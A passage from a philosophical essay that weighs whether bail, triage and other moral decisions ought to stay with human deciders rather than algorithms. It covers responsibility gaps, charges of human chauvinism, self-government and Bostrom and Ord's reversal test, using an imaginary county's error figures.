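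The comparison with markets is weakest on consent. A kidney seller and a buyer both agree to the sale, and the objection usually comes from someone else. A defendant hasn't agreed to let a program decide his case and may be the person who feels insulted, so it is harder to tell him that he shouldn't see it as an insult.

Some objections to markets also don't depend on convention. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of markets is conventional and matters less than their benefits, but argues that many critics object to the attitude a transaction embodies, whatever it symbolises. Buying a slave, for example, treats a person as property, and no change of custom could make that respectful. This kind of objection doesn't apply to all machine decisions. A county shows contempt for poor defendants if it buys the program because it thinks they aren't worth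 a judge's salary, but not if it buys it to keep harmless people out of jail.

Jonker discusses a related suggestion by Booth that accepting a market price for a good communicates, in every culture, that the good can be compared with others in that way. A bail program's threshold similarly implies how many days in jail are worth one missed court date. But a judge's decisions also imply a rate of exchange, even if nobody has written it down.

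### Bearing the weight of a decision

The argument from markets works only if the value of a human decision is purely symbolic, which several philosophers deny. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that judges owe defendants a human decision even when a machine would reach the same result. Someone has to "bear the moral weight", by which she means endorsing the judgment for this particular person while understanding what it will do to his life. She bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. If a court sentences a man to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, he deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes make the decision and tell him about it. Susienka thinks a machine can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and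 doesn't share human vulnerability.

Her argument covers relationships that already involve duties, such as those between judge and defendant, doctor and patient, or fellow citizens. She treats driverless cars and autonomous weapons separately, partly because their decisions are often too fast for a person to take back control. Someone could therefore accept her argument and still want driverless cars, which have the best-measured safety advantage of any machine in this debate.

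One of her other reasons is less convincing. She objects that a machine would judge her by her zip code and her parents' actions, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a patient who learns that one operation succeeds 95 percent of the time and another 75 percent has learned something important about his own prospects. Judges generalise from earlier defendants too. Her objection is a good one against a program that uses only a few facts about each person, but giving the program more facts might resolve it.

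If judges owe this recognition to defendants, a defendant can presumably waive it. Susienka seems to agree, since she doesn't think anyone should stop people who want an AI judge from having one. She mentions people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment in a country that has long applied its laws unequally.

She doubts that a machine and a responsible official could provide recognition together, because officials feel pressure to go along with the machine. But a judge could read the file, listen to the defendant, look at the program's recommendation and explain to him in person why she is adopting it. A judge who isn't allowed to reject the recommendation is only passing it on. If she can reject it, the court may lose some of the program's accuracy, as it did when bail judges overruled their program. Recognition therefore involves giving up some accuracy, though perhaps less than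 the court would lose by doing without the program. The judge could also decide to follow the program as a general policy, because it makes fewer mistakes than she does, and take responsibility for that policy. Doctors do something similar when they rely on a blood test, and few patients feel slighted.

Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity. Citizens who no longer make hard choices may lose the ability to make them and their sense of responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on someone standing in front of her may begin to ask whether the law is right. The public benefits from this, so a defendant can't waive the benefit. An official who approves results from a distance provides little of it. But judges might not need to decide every case to stay in practice. If the county gave them one bail case in ten, chosen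 at random, there would be about 30 extra wrongful detentions a year instead of 300.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Other defenders mainly want someone to be responsible for what happens. Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) made this argument about weapons, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, set out its steps. The argument is that waging war is wrong unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. When an autonomous weapon kills, none of the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine can justly be blamed. Nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, so using the weapon is wrong.

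Two of those three philosophers had earlier replied that if a weapon never made mistakes, it would be a mystery why it mattered that nobody could take the blame for them. The county can't use this reply, because its program makes 500 mistakes a year. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts that robots will make mistakes and argues that military ones should be able to respond properly to human blame. This might improve the robots, but a man jailed for a month by mistake probably wants an apology and compensation from someone who could have prevented it.

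In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that responsibility is the crucial question about autonomous weapons. Most defenders of these weapons point to their good consequences, but Simpson and Müller defend them without adding up harms and benefits across people. So someone who rejects the cost objection's way of weighing harms and benefits can still accept the weapons.

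In the county, the wrongly jailed man has a claim to an explanation, which he can drop, but he can't waive the public's need to know when its jail holds the wrong people. A machine and an official together could probably give him and the public most of what they need. The county could appoint someone who sees the program's error record, has the power to suspend it and must defend it in public, and it could compensate the people the program harms. Unlike a nurse who has two minutes to approve each recommendation, this official would control the program she answers for. Defendants might be better off than they are now, because American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

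In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) thinks that people will stay involved in moral decisions because machines can't bear responsibility for them. But Albright suggests, from evidence on bail decisions, that judges follow a program's recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame. If, as some theories hold, punishment is a message of condemnation that only a community can send, a program could at most advise on the sentence.

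### Deciding for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to autonomous weapons even if someone can be held responsible for what the weapons do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains their view that people who fight in a war must act for the right moral reasons. A machine can't do this, because it has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act for reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom most people wouldn't want in an army even if he attacked only legitimate targets.

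The blog tests this view with an example. A human soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time. A machine has no moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 percent of the time. For every 100 targets, the soldier makes 15 more mistakes than the machine, and it is hard to see how his good motives help the people he attacks by mistake.

Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022) concludes in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but might not. If reasons were all that mattered, only ideal troops would be better than the machine, and the machine might be preferable even to them if it saved more lives. Courts don't have ideal judges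 either, as the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed.

Skerker and colleagues offer a narrower objection. They think soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other agents who can understand the value of human life, so sending a machine breaks the agreement between the two sides. This gives each soldier a claim against the enemy. The argument is hard to extend to courts because a defendant has no such agreement with judges.

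A defendant might reasonably claim a right to a decision free of spite, and a program can give him that. A program cannot care about him, but if being cared about is only a benefit to him, he could waive it. If acting without moral reasons makes the decision itself wrong, however, his consent may not be enough to make it right. The officials who adopted the program could still have acted out of concern for defendants. Governments already calculate state pensions with formulas that cannot care about pensioners, and few people object, because the legislators who wrote the rules had reasons for them. It is less clear whether such reasons are enough when someone may go to jail.

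Another reply concerns what people lose when a machine chooses for them. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski 2023) gives the example of someone deciding between careers in music and accounting. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either, because an extra $500 a year for the accountant wouldn't settle the matter. Since there is no right answer, the person has to decide what kind of life to commit to, and a machine that chose for him would take that decision away. Kozlovski thinks a society makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether scarce care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

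The cost objection has little force against this argument, because a machine can't be more accurate than a human when there is no right answer. But the argument supports reserving only the choice between goals for humans, and a program could still apply the chosen goal to each patient.

### How much is a human decision worth?

The cost formula puts a price on each human decision. Suppose a city gives poor households $60 towards their winter heating bills. If clerks get 6 percent of applications wrong and a program gets 5 percent wrong, the clerks' extra mistakes cost 0.01 × $60, or 60 cents, per application. Many lonely pensioners would pay that to talk to someone. The clerks' wages cost more, since ten minutes per application at $30 an hour comes to $5.

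The price would be much higher in an emergency department where mistakes by triage nurses killed 4 in every 10,000 patients and a program's mistakes would kill 1, though no trial has reliably shown such a gap. If the department had 50,000 visits a year, keeping nurses in charge would result in 15 more deaths a year. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the price of a human decision would be over $3,000 per patient.

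Hardly anyone lives by the strict critic's principle that a human decision is never worth even one extra mistake. Families spend thousands on funerals, and hospitals pay chaplains with money that could have bought drugs. Someone who refused to spend even 60 cents on having a clerk decide would have to condemn this spending too.

At the other extreme, someone might hold that a human must decide no matter how many people die as a result, just as a state may never convict people without a trial. This would mean accepting the 15 deaths, or 150 if the hospital had ten times as many patients. But the patients who die have dignity too, and the hospital may not respect it by ranking them less accurately than it could. Purves and Jenkins make a similar point about war, that a weapon that spares more civilians may show them more respect. Many defenders of reserving moral decisions for humans don't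 go this far. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection.

A third view is that people have a claim to a human decision until the harm from honouring it reaches some threshold. This differs from weighing harms against benefits. In the county, having a judge decide adds an average of 0.9 days in jail per defendant. If defendants think having a judge is worth only half a day in jail, weighing harms against benefits favours the program. Someone who sets the threshold at five days would keep the judge, because they don't think every small gain should override a right.

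Critics will ask why the threshold is five days and not four. A defender can admit that the threshold is blurred, but still has to say what it measures. If it measured total deaths, a large hospital would reach it before a small one, and patients would have a right to a nurse in the village but not in the city. Measuring the extra risk to each patient avoids this problem, but the right could still disappear overnight because a company released a better program. Defenders could accept that, since governments also suspend freedom of movement when a disease turns out to be deadly enough. A threshold fits what many of them say better than either extreme does, but it also means that their claim could fail if a machine were good enough.

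### Who pays, and can each person choose?

Every defendant in the county gets a human judge, but only some go to jail because of it. If the benefit is recognition, at least the people who run the risk also receive the benefit. If the benefit is that citizens stay practised in making hard decisions, the public gains while defendants bear the risk, and Woods objects to this kind of burden on others. The public could instead compensate the people wrongly jailed. At $200 a day, the county's 9,000 extra days of wrongful jail would cost $1.8 million a year, and voters who refused to spend that could hardly say that human judges were worth more. But the county would have trouble working out whom to pay, because nobody knows which people in jail would have returned to court.

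Letting each person choose would seem to avoid the problem. A defendant who wants a human judge could accept the higher risk of wrongful jail, and one who distrusts the local judges could choose the program. Some people would probably welcome the program. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, though she sees this as a reason to ask why people have lost trust in one another.

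Letting applicants choose who decides works well for the heating grant, because one applicant's choice barely affects anyone else. In bail, defendants who can see the program's decision before choosing will accept it if it would release them and ask for a judge if it would jail them. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overruled advice to detain, so asking could well get them released. But some of those released would commit crimes, and the victims would have had no say in the choice. The county could make defendants choose before they see the result, although their lawyers would soon learn which judges were lenient.

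Some decisions don't allow individual choice. Patients waiting for the same liver can't each pick a different way of ranking the list. Letting people choose also doesn't protect the human judgment Susienka wants to preserve. If 95 percent of defendants chose the program, the county's judges would hear 500 bail cases a year instead of 10,000. With so little practice, they might get worse at deciding bail, and the defendants who still wanted a judge would then face an even higher risk of wrongful jail.

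## Is preferring a human decider a form of human chauvinism?

Most of the benefits people claim for a human decision come from something the decider does, such as a judge understanding the defendant or answering for a mistake. Critics ask why the decider has to be human to do these things. If nobody can give a reason, they say, the preference is human chauvinism, which means favouring humans merely because they are human. Philosophers first made this charge about the way people treat animals and the natural world, before the dispute about machines began.

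Peter Singer took the word "speciesism" from the writer Richard Ryder. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. In The New York Review of Books, Singer quoted the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason to torment it than skin colour was to torment a person. On this view, treating two beings differently requires a relevant difference between them, and species membership alone isn't one.

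Richard and Val Routley (1979), in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, made the test more exact. They define class chauvinism as treating those outside a class substantially worse without sufficient justification. Anyone who thinks that only humans matter morally has to name a trait that justifies this, and the trait must meet three conditions:

1. All properly functioning humans have it, including infants.
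2. No non-human has it.
3. It explains, without circularity, why humans may use whatever lacks it as a mere instrument.

The Routleys consider more than thirty traits, from using tools to making jokes, and reject them all. They argue that using language fails all three conditions. They also ask why the ability to reason should earn moral consideration when the ability to mix concrete doesn't, since concrete is a far more conspicuous feature of modern society. They suspect that a privileged class tends to overvalue whatever it is good at.

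A defender also cannot settle the question by definition, for example by saying that a "judgment" is by its nature made by a human. The Routleys compare this to defending a club that excludes people by pointing to the club's rules, which themselves still have to be justified.

### From whose interests count to who may decide

Singer and the Routleys were writing about whose interests count, while a rule that only humans may decide bail is about who decides. A court with only human judges could give full weight to the suffering of a dog. The Routleys make a similar point against people who think human values must serve human interests. They argue that a group that sets its own values need not set them in its own favour. For example, some people campaign to save a wilderness they never expect to see. So a society could reserve every moral decision for humans without being chauvinist in the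 Routleys' original sense.

The Routleys' first condition, that all humans have the trait, also stops applying when the question is who should judge. An infant's pain matters as much as anyone's, but infants aren't qualified to judge, and neither are most adults. Defenders of human judges therefore need only a trait that good human judges have and machines lack, which is much easier to find than one all humans share. They often cite moral responsibility for one's actions, more than most other traits. It is the only trait on the Routleys' list that fails the first condition alone, so their test may well allow it as a qualification for judging.

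The Routleys accept that some duties hold only between free and responsible agents, and others only within a political community. They picture these duties as nested rings, with highly intelligent social creatures in the innermost one. But they deny that the biological species is an important ring, and this part of their argument does apply to the choice of who makes moral decisions. If responsibility is what qualifies someone to judge, the rule should require a responsible decider instead of a human one.

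The two kinds of rule also differ in whom they might harm. People who ignore an animal's pain wrong the animal, but a county that keeps a program out of its bail court wrongs the program only if the program has interests, and the charge of chauvinism doesn't show that it does. Even if the program has interests, the county might not wrong it, since a county doesn't usually wrong a lawyer by declining to make her a judge. Most critics don't need to claim that the program is wronged. They object that the preference has no good reason behind it and, as Woods argues about bias against machines, that it harms other humans.

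### A capacity or a species?

The charge against human-only decisions works as a dilemma.

1. Defenders want humans to decide either because of some capacity humans have or simply because they are human.
2. If the reason is a capacity, it gives no ground for excluding a machine that has the capacity, or for accepting a human who lacks it.
3. If the reason is simply that they are human, it is the prejudice that critics allege.
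4. So defenders either have no reason to reserve the decision for humans as such, or they are prejudiced.

If a capacity such as pity is what qualifies someone to judge, a machine that came to feel pity would qualify, and a human judge who felt none would have to be removed. But courts don't test judges for pity, and hardly anyone who appeals to it proposes that they should. Critics take this as a sign that pity isn't the real reason for preferring human judges.

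The charge of chauvinism may be too hasty. A rule can use "human" as a rough stand-in for a capacity that is hard to measure, much as a blood bank turns away everyone who has recently visited a region with malaria, although most of them are healthy. If nearly all humans can feel pity and no existing machine can, a court that accepts only human judges will rarely appoint one who can't, and it avoids the awkwardness of testing them. Such a rule isn't chauvinist, but it is justified only as long as being human remains a reliable sign of the capacity. Anyone relying on it should be able to say what evidence would convince them that a machine had the capacity.

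In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi openly bases his objection to AI judges on a capacity, the ability to explain why someone ought to follow a ruling. He imagines a Martian who can predict the exact words a human judge would write from the position of every particle. People then give the Martian the judge's job, and he rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can say only that particles were arranged so that a human court's printer would have produced that ruling. A "syntax monster" reaches the same ruling from patterns in earlier texts. Neither explanation tells Tom why he *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI judges will always have this defect, however accurate they become, because they work from correlations.

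He applies the same standard to humans. If a human judge could explain a harsh sentence only by saying she had missed lunch, he thinks the defendant could reasonably ignore it. His objection excludes a Martian, a machine and any human who had no better explanation, so he isn't favouring his own species. He may still be wrong about machines. The thought experiment stipulates that the Martian cannot weigh reasons, but that doesn't show that machines can't. A physicist could in principle describe a human judge's brain entirely in terms of particles, and the judge might still be weighing reasons. Similarly, describing a machine in terms of correlations doesn't by itself settle whether it can weigh reasons.

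A different visitor is a harder case for defenders. Suppose Vela, from another planet, settles in the imaginary county and offers to decide bail. She understands testimony, pities the people in front of her, gives reasons for her rulings and accepts that the county may dismiss or jail her if she abuses her position. Over a long trial period, she wrongly detains 2 percent of defendants and releases dangerous people no more often than the county's judges do. Appointing her would cut wrongful detentions from 800 a year to 200.

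By stipulation, Vela has every capacity that defenders of human deciders usually mention. Many people who want to keep machines out of court would probably accept her, which would mean their objection was about capacities. Others would still refuse, and they need a reason that doesn't depend on capacities, for which there are three serious candidates.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams denied that favouring humans needs the kind of justification Singer asks for. Grau (2016) reconstructs and defends the lecture's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

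Williams starts from the claim that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe. Things matter to someone, and human ethics comes from humans. A critic who says that rationality or sentience is what counts therefore has to explain why. If the critic says that these traits are better in themselves, Williams replies that nobody outside humanity is ranking them. If the critic says that they matter to us, then so does being human. The critic's chosen trait has no firmer basis than the preference for humans he calls a prejudice, so "It's a human being" can be a reason by itself.

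The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports Williams's complaint that films make the choice between humans and aliens too easy, because their aliens are either monsters bent on killing everyone or, like E.T., lovable creatures who are human in all but looks. Williams instead imagined visitors who are wiser and morally better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without human prejudices, or perhaps without humans. He thought that people who fought back would be acting from loyalty to their species, much as a small nation resists absorption by a larger one. He doubted that someone who cared only about traits such as rationality could explain why they shouldn't help the visitors.

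The strongest objection to this argument is that racists can use it too, by saying that membership of their group matters to them and needs no further reason. Williams pointed out that when actual racists are challenged, they usually cite supposed differences in intelligence or character, which turn out to be rationalisations, whereas people who care about humans as humans seldom offer a further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history, because a racist could drop the bad biology and appeal to loyalty alone. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about people can be deep even if it could have been otherwise.

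That reading of Williams is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A town that gave all its public jobs to one race, and admitted that it had no reason except loyalty, would be no more just than other racist towns, even if it was more honest than most. Williams conceded that the structural difference doesn't "necessarily show that it isn't a prejudice". His argument does put a burden on critics, who also have to stop giving reasons somewhere, but it doesn't show that every stopping place is equally good.

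Legitimate loyalty also has limits. A father may save his own child from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's kidney to save her. *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence* objects that loyalty to one's species can't plausibly justify the range of practices towards animals that Williams presumably wanted to defend.

Loyalty to humans may not favour the human judge in the county. Williams's visitors threaten humans, so being loyal means resisting them. But Vela would spare 600 humans a year from wrongful jail, so someone who cared about humans above everything else would have good reason to appoint her.

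Williams might have seen a danger in that enthusiasm. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on the pro-animal-research site Speaking of Research, quotes his warning that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". That worry is reasonable when people think humans are so corrupt that anything else should rule them. But a county could appoint Vela without hating humanity, because fewer of its residents would go to jail by mistake. Loyalty supports the human judge only if it is loyalty to a human way of running things, which makes the argument similar to one about self-government.

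### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges even if machines become more accurate. They propose role-reversibility: in a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should be subject to the effects of such decisions themselves. Unlike a machine, a juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be on trial for theft, and knowing this should make her think "there but for the grace of God go I".

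Role-reversibility is a relation between two parties, so it isn't a capacity in the ordinary sense or, on its face, species membership. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?* similarly says that the ultimate decision in a criminal case should remain "a human (or at least role-reversible) one". Vela would meet this condition because she lives under the county's laws and can be sent to its jail. A program could meet it only if it had something to lose. The county could delete the program, but that wouldn't be a punishment if nothing matters to it.

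Not every human judge could end up in the position of the person being judged. Role-reversibility fits the criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, because almost any juror might face a criminal charge. But a judge who decides whether to deport a foreigner is often a citizen, who can't be deported. A strict reading of role-reversibility disqualifies this judge. A defender could loosen the test by saying that the judge might have been born abroad. But if the test lets people imagine a different birth, critics will ask why they can't also imagine a different species or a mind made of silicon. The loose version has to stop at humans to reserve the decision for them, so it relies on species membership. The strict version avoids chauvinism, but it doesn't support a general rule that humans must decide.

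Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions why it matters that judge and defendant could trade places. He argues that this reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, a human judge who could never face trial might grow careless or cruel, so her own exposure to the law protects defendants. If the aim is to protect defendants, a county could also do so by testing an AI judge on thousands of cases before using it and monitoring its errors afterwards.

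Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply to such doubts in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, saying that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Some judges are plausibly kinder because they can picture themselves in the dock. But people also show mercy to animals, whose place they will never take, so mercy doesn't seem to require role-reversibility. Role-reversibility doesn't guarantee mercy either, since plenty of judges who could end up in the dock are merciless.

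In October 2025 the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's law school held a mock trial based on a real case in which a judge had found a Black teenager guilty of robbery. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the jurors were ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and they unanimously acquitted him. One simulation can't show which verdict was right. But the defendant would presumably prefer the AI jury that acquitted him to the judge who convicted him, even though only the judge could ever be in his position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they never promised better verdicts. They think a verdict from someone who is subject to the same law as the defendant is a form of self-rule, worth having even if machines do better on every measurable result.

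### Self-government without superiority

Self-rule is probably the best answer to the charge of chauvinism, because it doesn't require anyone to think that humans are better. Suppose a neighbouring country's judges are wiser and fairer than a nation's own. The nation's citizens may still decline to let those judges run their courts. They can admit that the foreign judges would give better rulings and still claim that the courts are theirs to run. Colonial powers often said that they governed better than the people they ruled could govern themselves. The claim was frequently false, but most people now think that colonial rule would have been wrong even where it was true.

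On this view, a county that turns Vela down acts like the citizens who decline the foreign judges. Their reason, "these are our courts," appeals to a political relation, which the dilemma left out because it considered only capacity and species. The Routleys allowed for this kind of relation when they said that some duties hold only within a political community.

However, self-government requires only that humans keep control over who decides, which is less than many defenders want. It lets them have someone else decide each case. Several Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, and they still govern themselves because they can end the arrangement, as Barbados did in 2005. By the same reasoning, voters who appoint Vela or adopt a bail program still govern themselves if they can dismiss her or switch the program off.

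Paar (2026), a legal researcher at the University of Graz, would object to treating a program as one more kind of foreign judge. He argues that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making, that further improvement won't change this, and that democratic societies would have to radically rethink the judiciary's role to make room for AI judges. If he is right, a county office shouldn't be able to introduce them by buying software. But a democracy can rethink its institutions, so his argument is more about how large the change would be than about whether voters may choose it.

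The comparison with foreigners also weakens with time. If Vela lives in the county for forty years, pays its taxes and obeys its laws, she is no longer a foreigner in any ordinary sense. A rule that still kept her off the bench would look like the old rules that kept women off juries, and "our courts" would mean "human courts". Anyone who appeals to self-government has to say who belongs to the self-governing group, and a defender who answers "humans, whatever else is true of them" relies on the prejudice that critics alleged. Excluding a program without interests doesn't raise this problem, because it isn't a resident with a claim to take part. Excluding one with interests might, although having interests wouldn't settle whether it should have political rights.

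The argument from self-government also has little force outside public institutions. Citizens can say that they should control the courts because courts exercise power in their name, but a triage nurse doesn't govern patients on their behalf. A public health service could still let voters decide whether machines may rank patients, but a private hospital that insisted on human nurses would need another reason, such as a capacity the nurses have. If Vela ranked patients there better than the nurses did, self-government would be a poor justification to offer a patient whose stroke the nurses had missed.

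## What does the reversal test show about keeping decisions in human hands?

A voter who turns Vela away and can't say why may just be used to human judges. Status quo bias means judging an option better because it is how things already are. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect this bias. They wanted to know whether people who oppose raising human intelligence by safe medical means have good reasons or are only attached to the present level. They do not extend the test to machine deciders themselves.

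Part of their evidence comes from a survey of Californian electricity customers. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent kept theirs, and 5.8 percent chose the first group's more reliable service. Unless the two groups had opposite tastes, many people preferred whatever they already had.

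One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72 percent of participants chose a programme that was certain to save 200 over a gamble. When the researchers described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent chose it.

Loss aversion could lead someone to keep whichever bail system is already in place, whether judges or a program. In the imaginary county, switching from judges to the program would spare 600 people a year from wrongful jail but wrongly jail 300 others. Someone who counts each new victim three times as heavily as each person spared would compare 900 with 600 and keep the judges. If the program were already in place, switching to judges would wrongly jail 600 people and spare 300, so the same person would compare 1,800 with 300 and keep the program.

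### Turning the dial the other way

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad results overall. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is about peaks on a curve. Let W(x) be how good the overall results are when the quantity is x. If the curve is smooth, a small change d alters the results by about:

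W(x + d) − W(x) ≈ W′(x) × d

Here W′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. If it is positive, a small increase makes things better, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Small changes in both directions can make things worse only at a local optimum, where the slope is zero. Most points on most curves are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. It would be less of a coincidence if large changes in both directions made things worse, because a wide stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak. Someone who opposes both giving machines every bail decision and scrapping every formula now in use therefore has less to explain than someone who opposes a small step in either direction.

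The quantity to test is the share of moral decisions that machines make. Defenders of human deciders think raising this share would be bad. Lowering it would mean moving kidney matching from software to committees, so fewer patients would get a kidney. It might also mean making pilots fly through cloud without automation. Woods recalls that pilots once warned that cockpit computers would bring new dangers. They were right, since some pilots became complacent and understood their aircraft less well. But he thinks the safety gains are so much larger that giving them up would be morally irresponsible. Flying is mostly a skill, so kidney matching is the better example of a moral decision. Most defenders of human deciders would not want to reverse either change, so they have to explain why today's share is about right.

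### Explaining today's share

People who defend the current division of decisions between humans and machines can best explain it as the result of deliberate choices. Suppose people had considered decisions one by one and given machines only those that machines handle better, all things considered. Handing over one more decision would then do harm, and so would taking one back.

Bostrom and Ord accept a similar explanation for some biological traits, such as the size of the human heart, which evolution has probably tuned to the size of the body. But the explanation works only if conditions have stayed the same. Woods points out that in twenty years machines learned to translate texts and drive through cities, while human abilities changed little. Even if people had divided decisions perfectly between humans and machines ten years ago, that division would now be out of date. The actual division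 was less careful. In Britain, for instance, whether software or doctors allocate a liver depends on how the donor died.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay critical of Bostrom and Ord, suggests that attachment to existing arrangements may have lasting adaptive value. Perhaps it does, but a general caution about new things would count equally against good and bad programs.

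A complete ban on machine decisions can escape the test more easily. If programs decide none of a county's bail cases, their share can't go any lower, so there is no opposite change to consider. The best value can also lie at the end of a scale without being a coincidence. For example, courts decide no cases by tossing a coin, and the choice of zero needs no special explanation. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Reserving decisions for humans alone seems to be one of the exceptions.

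The test has more force against compromises, such as the rule in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consult a risk score but not treat it as decisive. Anyone who thinks judges should give the scores neither more nor less weight has to explain why the present weight is right. A defender might answer that the score corrects the judge's forecast while the judge weighs everything else. That is a proper answer, but it depends on evidence, and the judge in Dane County made much the same decisions with the score as without it.

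Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology whom Clarke cites, thinks that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that the present value is ideal and endorsing the change, and that they treat a human being as a set of separate quantities to optimise one at a time. The objection applies quite well to the share of *all* moral decisions reserved for humans. Someone may want machines to do more of the driving and less of the sentencing, and have no opinion about the total. Changing one part of a court's work also changes others. Once a program decides bail, the police may write their reports differently and lawyers may argue about the data instead of the defendant. This is a good reason to apply the test to one kind of decision at a time and to count the side effects. But the weight that a court gives to a risk score is still a fairly ordinary quantity that somebody has to set.

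A defender can also pass the test by wanting less automation than there is now. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Likewise, someone who wants risk scores out of the courts can't be accused of favouring the present arrangement, but they still have to answer the cost objection.

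### Costs, risks and duties

Bostrom and Ord allow two more reasons for keeping today's level, which could hold even if another level would be better. One is that changing would cost too much. The United States might do well to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. But the benefits of a one-time transition continue after it is over. If the county spent $9 million on new systems and training, and valued a day of wrongful jail at $200, the 9,000 days it avoided each year would repay the cost in five years.

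The other explanation is risk, since nobody knows the shape of the curve and a step that looks safe might lead somewhere much worse. Bostrom and Ord reply that it might also lead somewhere much better, so uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people without being able to foresee poetry or science. Clarke doubts the example because, although modern people live longer, there is no good evidence that they are happier. Unexpected benefits are also a weak argument for a bail program, which has a narrow purpose.

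Many defenders would offer neither explanation. Bostrom and Ord ask only about consequences and leave open whether there are duties that hold whatever the results. If a judge owes every defendant a human decision, as Susienka argues, it doesn't matter whether moving away from the present arrangement in either direction would make things worse. Imagining humans making more or fewer decisions can still reveal something about such a duty. A defender who would leave liver patients to a formula has to say why they are owed less than defendants. But this is the arbitrariness objection again, and a person could fail to answer it without being biased towards the status quo.

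### When the judges come back

Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with costs and risks. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and people should surely take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to keep intelligence at its old level. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let intelligence rise here, there is a strong initial case that it would have been good to use the therapy even if nobody had been poisoned.

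Similarly, suppose the county's judges retire faster than it can replace them, until those who remain can hear only half the bail cases. The other 5,000 defendants a year would have to wait in jail for weeks, so the county lets the program decide all the cases. Ten years later, plenty of good lawyers apply to be judges again. If the county goes back to its old system, it will wrongly jail 300 more people a year.

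Suppose a resident would keep the program. A neighbouring county never ran short and still uses judges. Its judges make as many mistakes as the judges here, and the program would make as many mistakes there as it does here. If the resident thinks the neighbours should keep their judges, she needs a reason for treating two counties with the same error rates differently. Her reason can't be that human judgment justifies 300 detentions, because she rejected that trade-off in her own county.

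The story differs somewhat from the original. The gene therapy kept intelligence where it was, whereas the program keeps hearings prompt but greatly increases the share of decisions that machines make. The two counties differ in their evidence as well as their habits, since one has ten years of results from its own courtrooms and the other would rely on results from elsewhere.

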